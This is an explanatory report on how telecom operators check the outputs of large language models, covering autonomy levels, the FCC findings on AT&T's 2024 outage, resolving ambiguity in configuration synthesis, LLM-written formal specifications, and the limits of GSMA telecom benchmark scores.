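# Verifying the outputs of large language models in telecommunications networks

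## How telecom networks use language models and what checking means

Telecom operators have begun using large language models (LLMs) to answer engineers' questions, find the causes of faults, write equipment settings and, in a few cases, change the live network. An LLM is a computer model that learns from a large body of text and generates new text piece by piece. It can give a wrong answer in the same confident tone as a right one, and errors can be serious because these networks carry calls to the ambulance service. Verifying an LLM's output means checking whether a particular answer, diagnosis, setting or action meets its requirements, preferably before anyone relies on it.

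### The network and the people who run it

A phone connects first to the radio access network (RAN), the masts and base stations that send and receive radio signals. The core network, which is mostly software in data centres, checks who a subscriber is, sets up calls and data sessions, and links them to other networks. The transport network connects the RAN to the core with fibre, microwave links and the routers that forward traffic.

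Engineers supervise all this from a network operations centre. Their network management systems collect alarms and measurements from the equipment and send settings back to it. Their operations support systems hold records such as the equipment inventory and the list of open faults. TM Forum, an industry association of operators and suppliers, says in its guide *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) that operations-centre work covers every task that needs no site visit, from analysing alarms to dispatching technicians. Most LLM use in running networks is for this work.

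3GPP, the body that writes the specifications for mobile networks, defines what the parts of a network do and which messages they exchange, so that a phone from one maker works with a base station from another. The specifications leave many values for the operator to choose. A configuration is the set of values that control how network equipment behaves, such as how much power an antenna transmits, which neighbouring cell takes over a moving phone's connection, and which route a packet follows. A configuration file can be correctly formatted and still contain a single wrong line that cuts off service to a town.

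An intent states the desired result but not the commands to achieve it, or, in TM Forum's terms, the "what" and not the "how". For example, "Keep video calls usable in the stadium during the match" is an intent, and the dozens of cell settings that might achieve it are the configuration. LLMs are suited to translating intents into configurations because an intent is expressed in ordinary language. Ordinary language is also vague, which makes the result harder to check.

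### How an LLM produces an output

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Most systems pick partly at random, in line with the probabilities. If the model gives "10" a probability of 0.6 and "20" a probability of 0.3 after "set the timer to", about six runs in ten will set the timer to 10 and three in ten to 20. A correct value in one run is therefore weak evidence that the next run will also be correct.

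Always picking the most likely token removes most of this variation but doesn't guarantee correct output, because the probability measures how well a token fits the text, not whether the statement is true. A command can follow a vendor's naming pattern exactly and not exist in the software release on the router. Such invented content is usually called hallucination. *RAG-driven Multi-Agent LLM Framework with Task Decomposition for Beyond 5G Auto-Configuration* (Sarıdaş, Salan and colleagues, 2026) reports hallucination and structural inconsistencies in complex, multi-step tasks. *Trustworthy AI for Telecom Systems* (2026), a white paper from the equipment maker Ericsson, adds that outputs can change with the phrasing of the question and that performance falls as the input grows longer, both of which matter when designing tests.

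Developers add other components to reduce these errors. Retrieval-augmented generation searches a store of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. Sarıdaş and colleagues use it to keep generated settings in line with technical standards and vendors' manuals. A checker can also compare the output with the retrieved passages. But the search may return the manual for last year's release, and the model may misread a correct passage.

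Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, specialised body of text. *Generative AI for Next-Generation Intent-Based Networking* describes a pipeline that extracts training material from 3GPP specifications, and models fine-tuned on this material significantly outperformed general-purpose ones on telecom tasks. Fine-tuning makes correct answers more likely, but it does not identify the answers that are still wrong.

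An agent is an LLM-based system that breaks a request into steps and carries out each one with a software tool, such as a database query, a test script, or a command that changes a cell. Each result goes back into the model's input and shapes the next step. Ericsson concludes that testers cannot list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take.

Much of what operators call AI contains no language model. GÉANT (2025), which runs the network linking Europe's research networks, separates traditional AI, which predicts or classifies, from generative models that can compose a configuration. KDDI Research (2025), the research arm of a Japanese operator, also separates models that learn one task from groups of LLM agents that take on general ones. A model that decides only whether to tilt an antenna up or down has a handful of possible outputs, and a tester can examine the effect of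 each, whereas an LLM can write anything. This report therefore does not count Verizon's nationwide rollout of radio-automation software as LLM use. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) describes the rollout's applications, which steer traffic and detect anomalous cells, and mentions no language model in them.

### Four kinds of output

The outputs that matter in network operations are written answers, fault diagnoses, configurations and code, and actions on the live network. In *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish outputs by whether they remain advice, take effect once a person approves them, or take effect automatically within an authorised scope. The same configuration file could fall into any of these three categories, and the consequences of an error in it would differ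 accordingly.

**Written answers** are text for a person to read, such as a reply about a specification or a repair procedure. In *Automation of Network Fault Analysis and Prospects for Autonomous Operations*, Fukushima, Funayama and colleagues describe an agent they built at the Japanese operator NTT DOCOMO. It retrieves knowledge from past maintenance work, analyses the cause of an alert and writes a corrective procedure, so it belongs to both of the first two kinds. They tried it on alerts from a commercial network and found its analyses and procedures comparable to those of experienced operators, but this doesn't show how often the agent or the operators were wrong. The agent only advises, so a bad step does harm only if an engineer follows it.

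**Fault diagnoses** identify a probable cause. On 4 February 2026, NTT DOCOMO began commercial use of a maintenance system that analyses traffic and alarm data from more than a million devices, identifies suspected points of failure and recommends actions to engineers. According to NTT DOCOMO's *DOCOMO Begins Commercial Deployment of Agentic AI System for Network Maintenance* (2026), the system cuts the response time for complex failures by more than half. NTT DOCOMO calls the system "agentic AI" but does not name a model. AWS (2026), which hosts the system on its cloud platform, mentions a toolkit for building agents but does not specify which steps an LLM performs.

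The LLM's role is clearer in MINDR, a diagnostic system from Deutsche Telekom. Deutsche Telekom (2026) describes it as LLM-driven, with several agents jointly assessing each hypothesis about the root cause. If the agents run on the same model, they may share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In early 2026, the operator planned MINDR's first production releases for later that year.

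**Configurations and code** go to machines, directly or after review. NTT DOCOMO opened a commercial 5G core on AWS's cloud on 26 February 2026. In the manual workflow NTT DOCOMO describes, engineers review more than 100 documents and the current configurations, then design, check and deploy the new values. Agents now choose the values, write the settings files and start the build by issuing instructions to GitOps, a method in which software keeps the running system identical to a set of stored files. NEC (2026), which supplied the core software, says this saves about 80% of construction time. NEC does not say whether the agents use an LLM, or whether an engineer still checks the values before deployment.

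AWS describes a design for Nokia's radio-management software that uses the Claude LLM. Agents generate settings for network slices, which are separate virtual networks on shared equipment, and Nokia's management software executes them.

**Actions** change the network while customers are using it. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian, which runs on Google's Gemini models, went live in Germany in November 2025. One agent searches public sources for coming events and estimates their size. Another checks the capacity of nearby antennas, monitors their measurements in real time and recommends changes. A third makes the changes by reallocating resources or adjusting settings. Geelen, in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*, reports more than 100 corrective actions in the first month. During the carnival season of February 2026, the system checked 611 mobile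 sites in advance and adjusted the five that reached peak load. Geelen mentions no human approval between the recommendation and the change in her earlier account of the launch. Her figures cover activity and time saved, but Deutsche Telekom's announcements don't include the number of actions that were correct.

RAN Guardian goes further than the pattern Zhang and colleagues consider typical. In that pattern, the LLM gathers evidence and proposes a change, while controllers, verifiers and authorisation mechanisms outside the model govern the change's execution.

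### Autonomy levels, and what changes at Level 4

The industry describes the shift from advice to action with a scale of six levels. TM Forum assigns a level according to who performs each of five tasks:

| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1, assisted | Shared | Shared | People | People | People |
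| 2, partial | System | Shared | Shared | People | People |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Shared | Shared | People |
| 4, high | System | System | System | System | Shared |
| 5, full | System | System | System | System | System |

At Level 3, a person still shares in the decision and can review a proposal before it takes effect, which provides an imperfect check on each output. Level 4 normally removes this review, so automatic checks, limits on the system's authority or quick reversal must deal with the errors an engineer would have caught. The requirements must also be written in advance in a form that software can test, because nobody is there to notice when a change follows every written rule but makes no sense on the night of a football final.

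Level 4 claims cover less than they appear to because the level applies to one scenario, such as fault management in the radio network, and never to an operator's whole network (Telecoms Tech News, 2026). By June 2026, TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators, while most operators remained between Levels 2 and 3 overall.

One of the 40 went to NBN Co, Australia's wholesale broadband operator, for handling a weather condition that bends radio signals and slows fixed wireless service. Ericsson (2026), the supplier, describes an AI agent that isolates the cause, applies a remedy and reverses it if necessary, without a person "in the standard operational flow". Ericsson does not call the agent an LLM. Its wording does not rule out human review of exceptions, and Telecoms Tech News cites research on 50 operators, none of which had removed the human reviewer from exception handling.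 If an LLM sorts the routine cases from the exceptions, that sorting needs checking too, because an unusual fault labelled as routine never reaches the reviewer.

A lower autonomy level does not guarantee a useful human check either. 3GPP's version of the scale, reproduced in iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, does not specify how people and systems divide a shared task. An engineer who clicks "approve" two hundred times a shift shares the decisions only formally. IETF's *LLM4Net* (2026), a draft for discussion among internet engineers, lists as an open research question how to make review "a meaningful control step rather than a procedural confirmation".

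### Verification, validation, certification and trust

People in the industry use these words loosely, but the differences between them affect what an engineer can conclude from a passed check. Suppose an operator wants to shut down a mast for repairs without cutting anyone off from emergency services. An engineer turns this into a requirement that every cell that stays on must have a working route to the emergency call centre. An LLM then writes the configuration.

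Verification is checking that the configuration meets the stated requirement. Software can trace the route from each remaining cell and find that every route works. Validation is checking that the requirement is what the operator needs. Here it is not, because the removed mast is the only one that covers a certain valley, so phones there will have no signal and people will be unable to call an ambulance. More testing of the LLM would not have found this problem, because the configuration meets the stated requirement.

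Certification is a formal statement by a body other than the developer that a product, system or organisation meets a published standard. The operator's management software might have an accurate certificate that is irrelevant to the valley. TM Forum's Level 4 "validations" are closer to certification, because an outside body assesses a system against a published scale.

Ericsson uses "trust" to mean ensuring that a system works as intended and does no harm. In practice, trust is the operator's decision whether to let an output take effect. Verification, validation and certification can each give grounds for that decision, but an operator can also trust a system without good grounds.

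### Five nines and error rates

Telecom engineers often set reliability targets as availability, the share of time a service works. A target of "five nines", or 99.999%, allows about 5.3 minutes of downtime a year (0.001% of 525,600 minutes).

Beside that figure, a model that gets 99% of test questions right looks a thousand times too unreliable. The comparison fails because availability is a share of time and an error rate is a share of outputs. Getting from one to the other takes several more quantities:

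expected downtime per year = outputs put into effect per year × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that cause an outage × minutes per outage

In an invented example, an operator puts 10,000 model outputs a year into effect and 1% of them, or 100, are wrong. If later checks and safeguards stop all but one in a thousand of these errors from causing an outage, and an outage lasts 30 minutes, the expected downtime is 3 minutes a year, which is within the target. If the operator instead uses a model that is wrong only 0.001% of the time, with no checks after it, and each error causes a four-hour outage, the expected downtime is 24 minutes a year, eight times as long even though the model makes a thousandth as many errors.

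Average downtime also doesn't show whether units fail separately or together. Operators reach high availability partly by duplicating equipment, assuming that two units seldom fail at the same time. Duplication doesn't protect against a wrong setting applied to both units, and an LLM that misreads a specification may repeat the error at every site it configures. The downtime figure also omits some failures. A cell that stays on air but routes emergency calls to the wrong call centre can still count as available.

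## Decide which outputs need which checks

An operator can have an engineer read a model's output, compare it with a manual, try it on a test network, or use software to prove that it has certain properties. Running every check on every output could easily cost more than the model saves, and some outputs take effect too quickly for any of these checks. The operator should therefore sort the outputs before choosing how to check them.

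### Four questions about each output

The harm an error could do depends on how many people the output reaches and what they would lose. A wrong power setting in one cell affects a few streets, but the same value in a template affects every cell that engineers build from it. An estimate of this harm should cover the worst plausible result as well as the usual one, because most wrong settings do little harm but a few cut off emergency calls.

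The checks an output needs depend partly on whether the operator can undo its effects. Restoring an old settings file may take seconds, but that doesn't always restore the service, and it doesn't help a caller who couldn't reach an ambulance in the meantime.

The choice of check depends partly on how soon someone would notice an error. A dead cell normally raises an alarm within minutes, but a wrong setting on a backup link can stay hidden until the main link fails months later, when nobody remembers the change.

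The choice of check depends partly on how much time is available. A planned change can wait a day for a test, but during an outage each minute of checking may prolong the outage by a minute. When a moving phone's connection passes from one cell to another, known as a handover, there is a fraction of a second to check the choice of the new cell.

Here is how the answers might look for four common outputs:

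| Output | Cost of an error | Can the operator undo it? | How soon would anyone notice? | Time to check | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service answer about a tariff | Usually one customer's money or time | Usually, with a correction and a refund | Perhaps never, if the customer believes it | Seconds | Automatic comparison with approved text; regular audits of a sample |
| Fault diagnosis for an engineer | A longer outage, or a repair to the wrong part | The advice, yes; the lost time, no | When the repair doesn't work | Minutes | Engineer compares the suspected cause with the evidence before acting |
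| Routing change | Up to the whole network | The setting, yes; its effects, not always | Minutes for a lost route; months for a faulty backup | Hours or days, if planned | Formal check, rehearsal, staged release and a prepared way back |
| Automatic handover decision | One dropped call, or thousands if every cell repeats the error | No, though the phone can reconnect | One drop, perhaps never; a pattern, once statistics arrive | A fraction of a second | Advance tests of the decision rule; fixed limits; monitoring of dropped calls |

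The answers need to be considered together. If an error would do serious and lasting harm, the output needs a check before it takes effect, however quickly someone would notice the error. If errors are minor, obvious and easy to reverse, monitoring after the fact may be enough. Errors in customer-service answers do little harm but are nearly invisible, because a customer who believes a wrong answer doesn't complain, so the operator has to look for them.

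Sometimes there isn't enough time for an adequate check. Zhang and colleagues argue that trustworthy autonomy depends on matching what a system can infer, what it can verify and what it has authority to execute. If the operator can't verify an output in time, it makes sense to reduce the system's authority. For handovers, the LLM can be limited to proposing fixed thresholds, which conventional software then uses to make each decision. Because the thresholds are a configuration, the operator can spend hours checking them.

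### The AT&T Mobility outage of 22 February 2024

On 22 February 2024, an employee's configuration error cut off AT&T Mobility's customers across the United States. No LLM was involved. In *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings*, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2024) set out which checks should have caught the error.

At 2:42 a.m. US Central time, during a routine maintenance window, an employee put a new piece of equipment into service to expand the network's functions and capacity. The equipment was misconfigured, and downstream equipment passed the error further into the network. Three minutes later, the network entered a protective mode that disconnected every device.

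Voice and 5G data services stopped for all users, affecting more than 125 million registered devices. The outage blocked more than 92 million voice calls and prevented more than 25,000 calls to emergency call centres. Phones have an emergency-only mode for when they can't register with a network, but this also failed for any phone attached to an AT&T mast. FirstNet, the dedicated US network for public safety agencies, went down too.

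Full restoration took at least 12 hours. A customer without service for that whole time had as much downtime as five-nines (99.999%) availability allows in about 137 years.

Removing the faulty equipment took only about two of those hours. Every phone then tried to register again at once, which overwhelmed the registration systems. Registrations returned to normal at 12:30 p.m., but some emergency calls kept failing after that. Engineers could undo the setting, but an operator who relied on the rollback plan would have underestimated how long it would take to restore customers' service.

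The FCC found gaps at almost every stage. AT&T's procedures required a colleague to review the configuration, but nobody did. Laboratory tests did not reveal the error or how such an error could affect the wider network. A different employee then loaded the change, and no control confirmed that anyone had approved it. If AT&T tested the equipment after installation, the tests missed the fault. The downstream equipment also lacked controls that, according to the FCC, would have prevented the outage despite the configuration error.

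All of these checks apply equally to a configuration that an LLM writes. In a later notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024), the FCC judged that established industry practices could probably have prevented or reduced the outage. These practices include a documented plan for backing out of a change, trials in a laboratory that simulates the network and its load, and tests before and after the change. They had existed for almost a decade or longer, so the failure was in enforcing them. After the outage, AT&T adopted procedures that block maintenance work until someone confirms that the required peer reviews are complete. An operator that connects an LLM to its network needs the same kind of block, because the model could submit far more changes than a night shift of engineers.

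### A check needs a written statement of what correct means

AT&T had written design and installation procedures that the missing reviewer could have applied. Many LLM outputs have no such standard. A person or a program can complete a check such as "Confirm that traffic to these addresses leaves through the northern exchange and that no other route changes", but not one as vague as "Check the routing change". Engineers easily forget to check that other routes stay the same, because a request describes what should change and seldom lists everything that shouldn't.

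The request itself may also be unclear. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (Alsamarneh and Alhussein, 2026) separates missing values from unclear descriptions of the task. A request to watch traffic on "the port serving our core switch uplink" lacks a value because it doesn't identify the port. A description can be unclear because vendors use different words for similar features. For example, Juniper calls a security feature "persistent-learning", while Cisco calls a similar one "sticky".

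In one test, a small version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned for one Juniper switch received 198 requests, about three-quarters of them ambiguous to some degree. Its commands matched the reference exactly 20% of the time without further context, and 67% of the time when it also received the general form of the right command. These figures are a poor guide to current accuracy, because exact matching counts an equivalent command as wrong and larger models may do better.

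Alsamarneh and Alhussein measured how widely the model spread its probability over the alternatives at each word of a command. A wide spread on values, such as a port number, tended to accompany requests that left values out, and a wide spread on command words tended to accompany unclear descriptions. The correlations were mostly moderate, between 0.36 and 0.54, though the one for missing values reached 0.85 when the model had the general form of the command. A system could use the spread to decide to ask "which port?" instead of asking the engineer to rephrase the whole request, but it wouldn't catch a request that the model misinterprets with high confidence.

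### Asking the engineer to choose between behaviours

A request that is clear on its own can also become ambiguous when combined with the existing configuration. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) identifies overlapping rules and conflicting priorities as the most common sources of ambiguity that requires clarification.

The problem arises because routers check rules in order. A route map is a list of rules for accepting, refusing or altering the routes that networks announce to one another. The router applies the first rule that matches a route, and refuses a route that matches none. Access control lists (ACLs) work the same way for packets. An engineer who asks for a new rule may describe exactly what it should do without saying where in the list it belongs. *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) argues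 that even a model that never hallucinates would face this problem, because it can't read the engineer's mind.

In the paper's example, a route map has three rules. Rule 10 rejects routes that originate in network number 32, rule 20 rejects certain address ranges, and rule 30 accepts routes with a preference value of 300. The engineer wants a new rule that accepts routes to the range 100.0.0.0/16 with the label 300:3 and sets their metric (a number that helps neighbouring networks choose between routes) to 55. A route that originates in network 32 and has that range and label matches both the new rule and rule 10. The router accepts this route if the new rule is at the top of the list and rejects it if the new rule is at the bottom.

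The Clarify system first has GPT-4 write the new rule without seeing the route map. GPT-4 also writes a short specification of the rule, which the engineer checks against the original request. Batfish, a network verifier, tests whether the rule meets the specification. If it doesn't, GPT-4 tries again, and after a set number of failures the engineer takes over.

Clarify then has to place the rule. Batfish compares the route maps that different positions would produce and finds a route that they treat differently. The engineer sees this route and both outcomes, "accept with metric 55" and "refuse", and picks one. Mondal and colleagues use Batfish for this step because the candidate route maps have precise meanings, and so does the goal of finding a difference in their behaviour. The engineer can decide what should happen to the route without working out the effect of the rule's position.

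A new rule could go in many positions in a long list, so the proposed system uses a binary search to choose one. It collects the existing rules that can match the same routes as the new rule and takes the middle one. The engineer then answers a question about a route that matches both the middle rule and the new one. Each answer eliminates about half of the remaining positions. With *n* overlapping rules, at most *n* + 1 positions differ in effect, so the engineer answers about log₂(*n* + 1) questions, or seven for 100 overlapping rules.

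The search works only if a suitable position exists. Suppose routes A and B both match the new rule, and the engineer wants A to keep its old treatment and B to get the new one. The existing rule that handles A must then come before the one that handles B, so that the new rule can go between them. Otherwise, no single insertion can produce both results.

Mondal and colleagues also measured how often rules overlap in practice. In a large cloud provider's network, 69 of 237 ACLs had at least one overlap, and 48 of those had more than 20. Of 800 routing policies, 140 contained overlaps. On a university campus, 37.7% of 11,088 ACLs had rules that prescribed different actions for the same packet. This share falls to about 18.6% after excluding pairs in which one rule's packets are a subset of the other's, as when a narrow exception precedes a general ban. Only 2 of the campus's 169 route maps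 had overlaps. Neither network belongs to a telecom operator, and their results differ enough that an operator should probably count its own overlaps before judging how large the problem is.

The evaluation of Clarify itself is small. The researchers invented a network with five policies, one of which prevented two internet providers from reaching each other through the network. They used Clarify to write the route maps for the three routers from scratch. The 14 route maps required 33 calls to GPT-4 and 17 choices by the user. GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly at the first attempt, so the 17 choices reflect information missing from the requests rather than mistakes by the model. The evaluation doesn't show how often a working engineer would choose the wrong behaviour.

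The preprint describes the work as "only a toy demonstration". Its prototype can place a rule only at the top or bottom of a list, so the binary search remains a proposal. The published version, *Tackling Ambiguity in User Intent for LLM-based Network Configuration Synthesis* (2025), adds that inserting several rules one after another can fail even when a valid arrangement exists. Clarify also can't modify or delete existing rules, which engineers routinely do.

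### Unwritten rules and unknown causes

Clarify can prompt users about a conflict in the configuration, but some rules aren't written down. Experienced engineers may know never to restart a particular router in the evening because a hospital's backup line runs through it. If an LLM scheduled the restart for 8 p.m., the schedule would pass every written check.

Network configurations don't record the reasons for the decisions in them. A network verifier can show that one server can reach another, but not whether anyone still wants it to. In *Towards Intelligent Network Configuration Management with LLMs*, Ding tries to recover the reasons from labels in address records, the settings along the path and the history of changes. A preliminary version recovered the exact intent in 71% of cases. At that rate, its results could be useful as suggestions for an engineer to confirm, but they can't serve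 as the standard for a check. Using the current configuration as the standard is no safer, because every mistake already in it would become a requirement.

A fault diagnosis may have no known right answer. Engineers often restart a device, see the fault disappear and close the case without learning the cause. Even a long investigation can produce several answers. AT&T blamed its outage on an incorrect process during network expansion. The FCC named an employee's configuration error as the direct cause, but also found that better controls on the downstream equipment would have prevented the outage. An engineer restoring service needs to know about the faulty new equipment, while one working to prevent the next outage also needs to know about the missing controls.

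The operator has to state what a diagnosis is for before anyone can mark it right or wrong. An engineer can test whether a diagnosis "identifies the equipment to remove so that phones can start registering again." The standard "identifies the root cause" is much harder to apply, because it leaves open which of several contributing causes counts.

### When one model writes both the requirement and the output

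Writing requirements takes time, and an LLM can do that too, but the same misunderstanding may then end up in both the requirements and the output they are meant to check. Suppose a model takes "block traffic from the guest network" to mean web traffic only, and writes both a rule and a specification to block just that. The rule passes verification, but all other traffic from the guest network still gets through. In Clarify, the only protection against this kind of error is that an engineer reads the specification. That is reasonable for a single rule, but the review work grows quickly with the number of rules.

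*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a related risk in ordinary C programs, where people wrote the code and LLMs wrote only the specifications. Three LLMs received a plain-language requirement and a program that failed to meet it, but weren't told that the program was wrong. Each model wrote a formal specification, and a verifier checked the program against it. Faithful specifications should have made all 903 wrong programs fail.

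Only about a quarter of the programs received a specification that compiled and that the researchers' tests classed as faithful. Most of the other specifications failed to compile, misstated the requirement or were too complex to classify. The dangerous cases were the 83 wrong programs that passed with GPT-5.4-mini, the 69 with DeepSeek-v4-pro and the 33 with GPT-5.5. In more than half of these cases for each model, the specification reproduced the program's error. Repeated revision with feedback from the verifier raised the overall share of faithful specifications from 25% to 29%, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with it. The exact shares are uncertain because the researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes and their automatic classification agreed only moderately with human judgement.

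A faulty specification can also make a correct program fail verification. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) gives the example of a program that should return the first of the longest strings in a list. A model wrote a specification that compiled without errors, but no result could satisfy it if the longest string appeared twice. An engineer who trusted the specification would look for a fault in a correct program.

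One precaution is to have the model write the requirement from the intent alone, without seeing the output, so that it can't copy the output's errors. In Wang and colleagues' tests on correct programs, 9% of the models' specifications passed the verifier when the models saw only the requirement and the program's interface, compared with 18% when they also saw the code. A program verifier needs details of the code's inner workings, such as what stays true on each pass through a loop. Route maps and ACLs are simpler, so hiding the output probably reduces the pass rate less for them, but the study didn't cover network configurations. Hiding the output also doesn't help if the model misreads the intent in the same way when writing the output and the requirement.

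Engineers can test the requirement itself by running the verifier on a few deliberately broken configurations. If one passes, the requirement is too weak. Engineers can also write permanent requirements for the operator to apply to every change. For the mast repair described earlier, one of these would be that every place with coverage today must keep a signal from a cell with a working route to the emergency call centre. An LLM that misreads the repair request can't weaken that requirement, because it was written before the request existed.

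## Test the model before use, and know what the score leaves out

Before checking individual outputs, an operator has to decide whether the model is good enough for the job. The evidence is usually an accuracy score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. The score is the share of questions the model gets right. The main public benchmarks for telecoms come from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. In October 2025, GSMA reported that even the best models scored under 30 at writing configurations. In June 2026, a new model averaged 89.6% on GSMA's leaderboard. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show that models became good at writing configurations in those eight months.

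### The GSMA benchmarks

GSMA (2025) published its first set in February 2025, with general problems in mathematics and logic alongside the telecom questions. For version 2.0, which GSMA (2025) released that October, 12 operators proposed 34 uses of AI. The published results cover five tests:

| Benchmark | What the model receives | What it returns | Marking | Job it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
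| TeleQnA (10,000 items) | A question about telecom terms, research or standards, with possible answers | One of the answers | Comparison with a key | Answering an engineer's factual question |
| TeleLogs (800 items) | A symptom, radio measurements and settings, usually with eight possible causes | One of the causes | Comparison with a key | Diagnosing a fault |
| TeleMath (500 items) | An engineering problem, such as how much of a signal's power reaches a phone | A number | Comparison with a key | Planning and capacity calculations |
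| 3GPP-TSG | An excerpt from a 3GPP document | The working group responsible for it | Comparison with a key | Finding and sorting standards |
| TeleYAML (300 items) | A request in ordinary language | A settings file for the 5G core | A mark from 1 to 10 by another LLM | Writing configurations |

3GPP-TSG is the test least related to the job. The model has to name the group that wrote a clause, which few operations engineers need to do, though the test gives some indication of whether a model can tell similar parts of the standards apart. TeleLogs is closer to daily work, but its cases are synthetic, generated from traces of real networks.

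TeleYAML is the only one of the five that requires an answer longer than a number or a label. The model has to write a file, and two different files can both be right, so simply comparing the file with an answer key won't work. Instead, an LLM, GPT-oss-120B, reads the request, the model's file and a reference solution, and scores the file for correctness, completeness, fit with the intent and quality of reasoning.

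This kind of marking can miss small errors with large effects. Suppose a request asks for a network slice for factory robots that need very fast responses. The standard 3GPP code for a low-latency slice is 2, and the code for ordinary mobile broadband is 1. A file with 1 instead of 2 could match the reference almost everywhere else, so the judge might mark it highly, but the robots would get the wrong service. The judge, GPT-oss-120B, also does poorly on some telecom tests, scoring 46% on TeleLogs and 37% on 3GPP-TSG in GSMA's *Open Telco Leaderboard Dataset* for January 2026. Having a reference solution makes judging a file easier than writing one, but it helps less when the file is a valid alternative to the reference.

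### Why 89.6% doesn't replace "under 30"

In October 2025, GPT-5 scored 27.07 on TeleYAML and Grok-4-fast scored 26.67. Powell, in *GSMA Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks ranks frontier AI models for Telco AI*, called this a shared obstacle to automation. GSMA doesn't explain in its announcement how marks from 1 to 10 became these scores, so they can't be read as the percentage of files that would work.

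The 89.6% is the average score of TelecomGPT-R1, an open model with 27 billion parameters that Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi launched on 22 June 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *Khalifa University built AI model tops global telco leaderboard* (2026). *TelecomGPT-R1* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the seven benchmark scores behind that average, which range from 82.4% on TeleMath to 99.0% on TeleLogs. The other five benchmarks are TeleQnA, 3GPP-TSG and three newer tests: TeleTables, on tables in 3GPP specifications; ORANBench, on open radio access network standards; and srsRANBench, on the code of an open-source radio network.

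TeleYAML isn't among the seven. GSMA's *Open Telco Leaderboard Scores*, which lists 83 models, doesn't include it either, so the 89.6% isn't evidence that models have become better at writing configurations.

Leaving out a hard benchmark raises a model's average without any change in the model. GPT-5 averaged 65.6 over the five benchmarks of October 2025, but 75.2 without TeleYAML. The leaderboard averages whatever scores are available for each model, so a model that was not tested on a hard benchmark can rank above one that was.

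Scores also depend on test conditions. TelecomGPT-R1 was tested on an easier version of TeleTables. According to the model card, *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026), the developers put the table's contents into the prompt, so the model had to read the table but not remember it. It scored 88.0%, against 61.8% for an AT&T model and 37.0% for GPT-5. Qwen3.5-27B, the general model on which TelecomGPT-R1 is built, scored 84.9% before any telecom training, which suggests that the easier version accounts for most of the gap. Over the other six tests, the AT&T model averages 90.0% and TelecomGPT-R1 89.9%.

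Powell reports in *AT&T’s OTel 2.0 is now live* that AT&T has since taken first place with a newer model, OTel 2.0. The top three are all models that their developers adapted to telecoms.

Scores from different editions of the leaderboard are hard to compare, even when the benchmark keeps its name. GPT-5 scored 70.27 on TeleMath in October 2025, and its successor GPT-5.2 scored 39 in January 2026. It is more likely that the questions or the procedure changed than that the newer model is so much worse at mathematics. In *Questions about this leaderboard*, a user named htkong noticed large differences between the same model's scores on two Open Telco leaderboards and asked whether they used the same method. An operator should compare models only within one edition, and preferably test the candidates itself.

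### How much of a score is chance

The January 2026 dataset gives a standard error for each score, which estimates how much the score would typically vary if GSMA drew a different set of items from the same pool. Google's Gemini 3 Flash preview, for example, scored 38 on 100 TeleMath items, with a standard error of 4.88. For items that are simply right or wrong, the formula is:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / (*n* − 1))

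Here *p* is the share of right answers and *n* is the number of items. With *p* = 0.38 and *n* = 100, the standard error is √(0.2356 / 99) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, from roughly 28% to 48%.

Most of the differences between the top scores in that TeleMath table fall within such intervals. GPT-5.2 scored 39, Gemini 3 Flash 38, GPT-5 mini 37 and Claude Opus 4.5 35. If the samples were independent, the four-point difference between the first and last of these would have a standard error of nearly seven points. Comparing two models question by question on the same set usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores.

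Halving the standard error takes four times as many test items. An operator needs about 1,000 items to measure a score of 38 to within three points either way. GSMA used 1,000 for TeleQnA in January, and the intervals for the leading models' scores extend about 2.3 points either way.

A larger sample of test questions reduces only the error that comes from which questions were drawn. If the pool contains no questions about the routers an operator owns, drawing more from it won't show how well the model knows those routers.

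### Severity, and faults that aren't in the test

An accuracy score gives every mistake the same weight. A model that scored 99% on the 586 items in GSMA's current version of TeleLogs would get about six diagnoses wrong. The score would be the same whether those mistakes might send a technician to the wrong cabinet or leave a dead emergency line undiscovered.

The range of faults is narrow as well. Wang, Wu and colleagues trained TelecomGPT-R1 on cases in which a phone's download speed falls for one of eight reasons, such as the antenna tilting too far down, the phone changing cells too often, or the car carrying it going too fast. The list doesn't include a cut fibre, a failed power supply or an expired security certificate, so a model that always picks from the list will get those faults wrong.

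The training also explains much of the 99%. The researchers wrote fixed diagnostic rules, and a program applied them to each case to produce worked examples. In a second stage, the model generated several answers to each case and was rewarded for a right answer, with partial credit for a correct diagnosis that rested on correct calculations. The score on TeleLogs was 52.4% before telecom training, 64.8% after the worked examples and 99.0% after the second stage. This is a large gain on one kind of problem. For faults that fit the rules, a conventional program that applies them might do as well, and it would give the same answer every time.

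### Repeated runs and the textbook-question study

Because an LLM's answers can vary from run to run, two models with the same average score can differ greatly in consistency. Suppose two models each average 90% over many runs of a 100-question test. The first always gets the same 90 questions right and the other 10 wrong. The second has a 90% chance of getting each question right on each run, so it gets a given question right five times in a row only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Engineers can learn which topics to avoid with the first model, but the second could get any question wrong.

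Wang, Wu and colleagues set the public models in their comparison to output the most likely token at every step, which hides most of this variation.

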